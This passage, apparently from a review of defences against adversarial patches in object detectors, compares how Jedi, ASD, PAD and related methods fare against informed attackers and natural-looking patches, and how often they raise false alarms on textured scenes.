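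Their argument doesn't settle whether high-frequency noise helps defences that use a fixed test. Jedi learns to complete a patch's outline but relies on entropy to locate it. In Jing and colleagues' tests, it found only 7% and 5% of the patches in two natural-looking designs, one of them a flower. In a separate test on street scenes, Jedi and the other four defences each found every patch of localised noise. A natural-looking patch that resembles fur may contain much more fine detail than one that resembles a drawing.

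ASD with adversarial training kept Faster R-CNN's precision between 89.6% and 92.7% against five of the GAN patches by Hu and colleagues. This is encouraging, but the attacker made the patches without knowing the defence, and mostly for other detectors. Zhang and colleagues give no result for adversarial training alone, so it isn't clear how much the frequency test contributed.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence can matter more than the style of the patch. ASD without adversarial training kept precision at 83.8% against a conventional patch made by someone unaware of the defence, but at 58.8% against an informed attacker. Zheng and colleagues found local gradients smoothing relatively easy to bypass, because not every effective patch needs abrupt changes between pixels. They found Jedi more resistant and suggest that lowering a patch's entropy also weakens the attack. PAD held up best,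 partly because its complex segmentation model gives the attacker no usable gradient, though this may only make a successful attack harder to find.

### False alarms on textured objects

Checked shirts, foliage, brickwork and printed text all contain strong local contrast, so a frequency test will sometimes flag them. How much this harms detection depends on what the defence does to the flagged areas. On clean images, local gradients smoothing lowered Faster R-CNN's precision by 4.1 points in Zheng's tests, which filled the flagged areas, but by only 0.3 points in Zhang's. Blurring or darkening a patterned shirt usually leaves enough of the person visible for the detector to find them.

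Zhang and colleagues therefore consider false alarms on clothing a minor concern. But when they lowered the threshold from 0.17 to 0.05, precision against the flat patch fell from 88.0% to 71.2%, presumably because ASD blurred too much of the people and their surroundings.

A defence can also damage parts of the image that other users need without lowering its detection scores. Jing and colleagues found that recent defences sometimes erased faces and shop windows without affecting the detection of pedestrians. In their tests with one of the natural-looking designs, NutNet wrongly flagged a noticeable area in 99.7% of images and PAD in 88.2%. Neither is a frequency test, so the problem isn't unique to methods that search for noise. An operator who needs to identify a face or read a sign can't judge a defence by its pedestrian detection scores alone.

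False alarms are even more serious if the system alerts a guard instead of just blurring the region. Suppose one image in 1,000 contains a patch, and a test flags 95% of the images with patches and 5% of those without. Out of 100,000 images, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so about 98% of its alerts would be false. The share could easily be higher for a camera facing a busy shopping street full of patterned clothes and signs.
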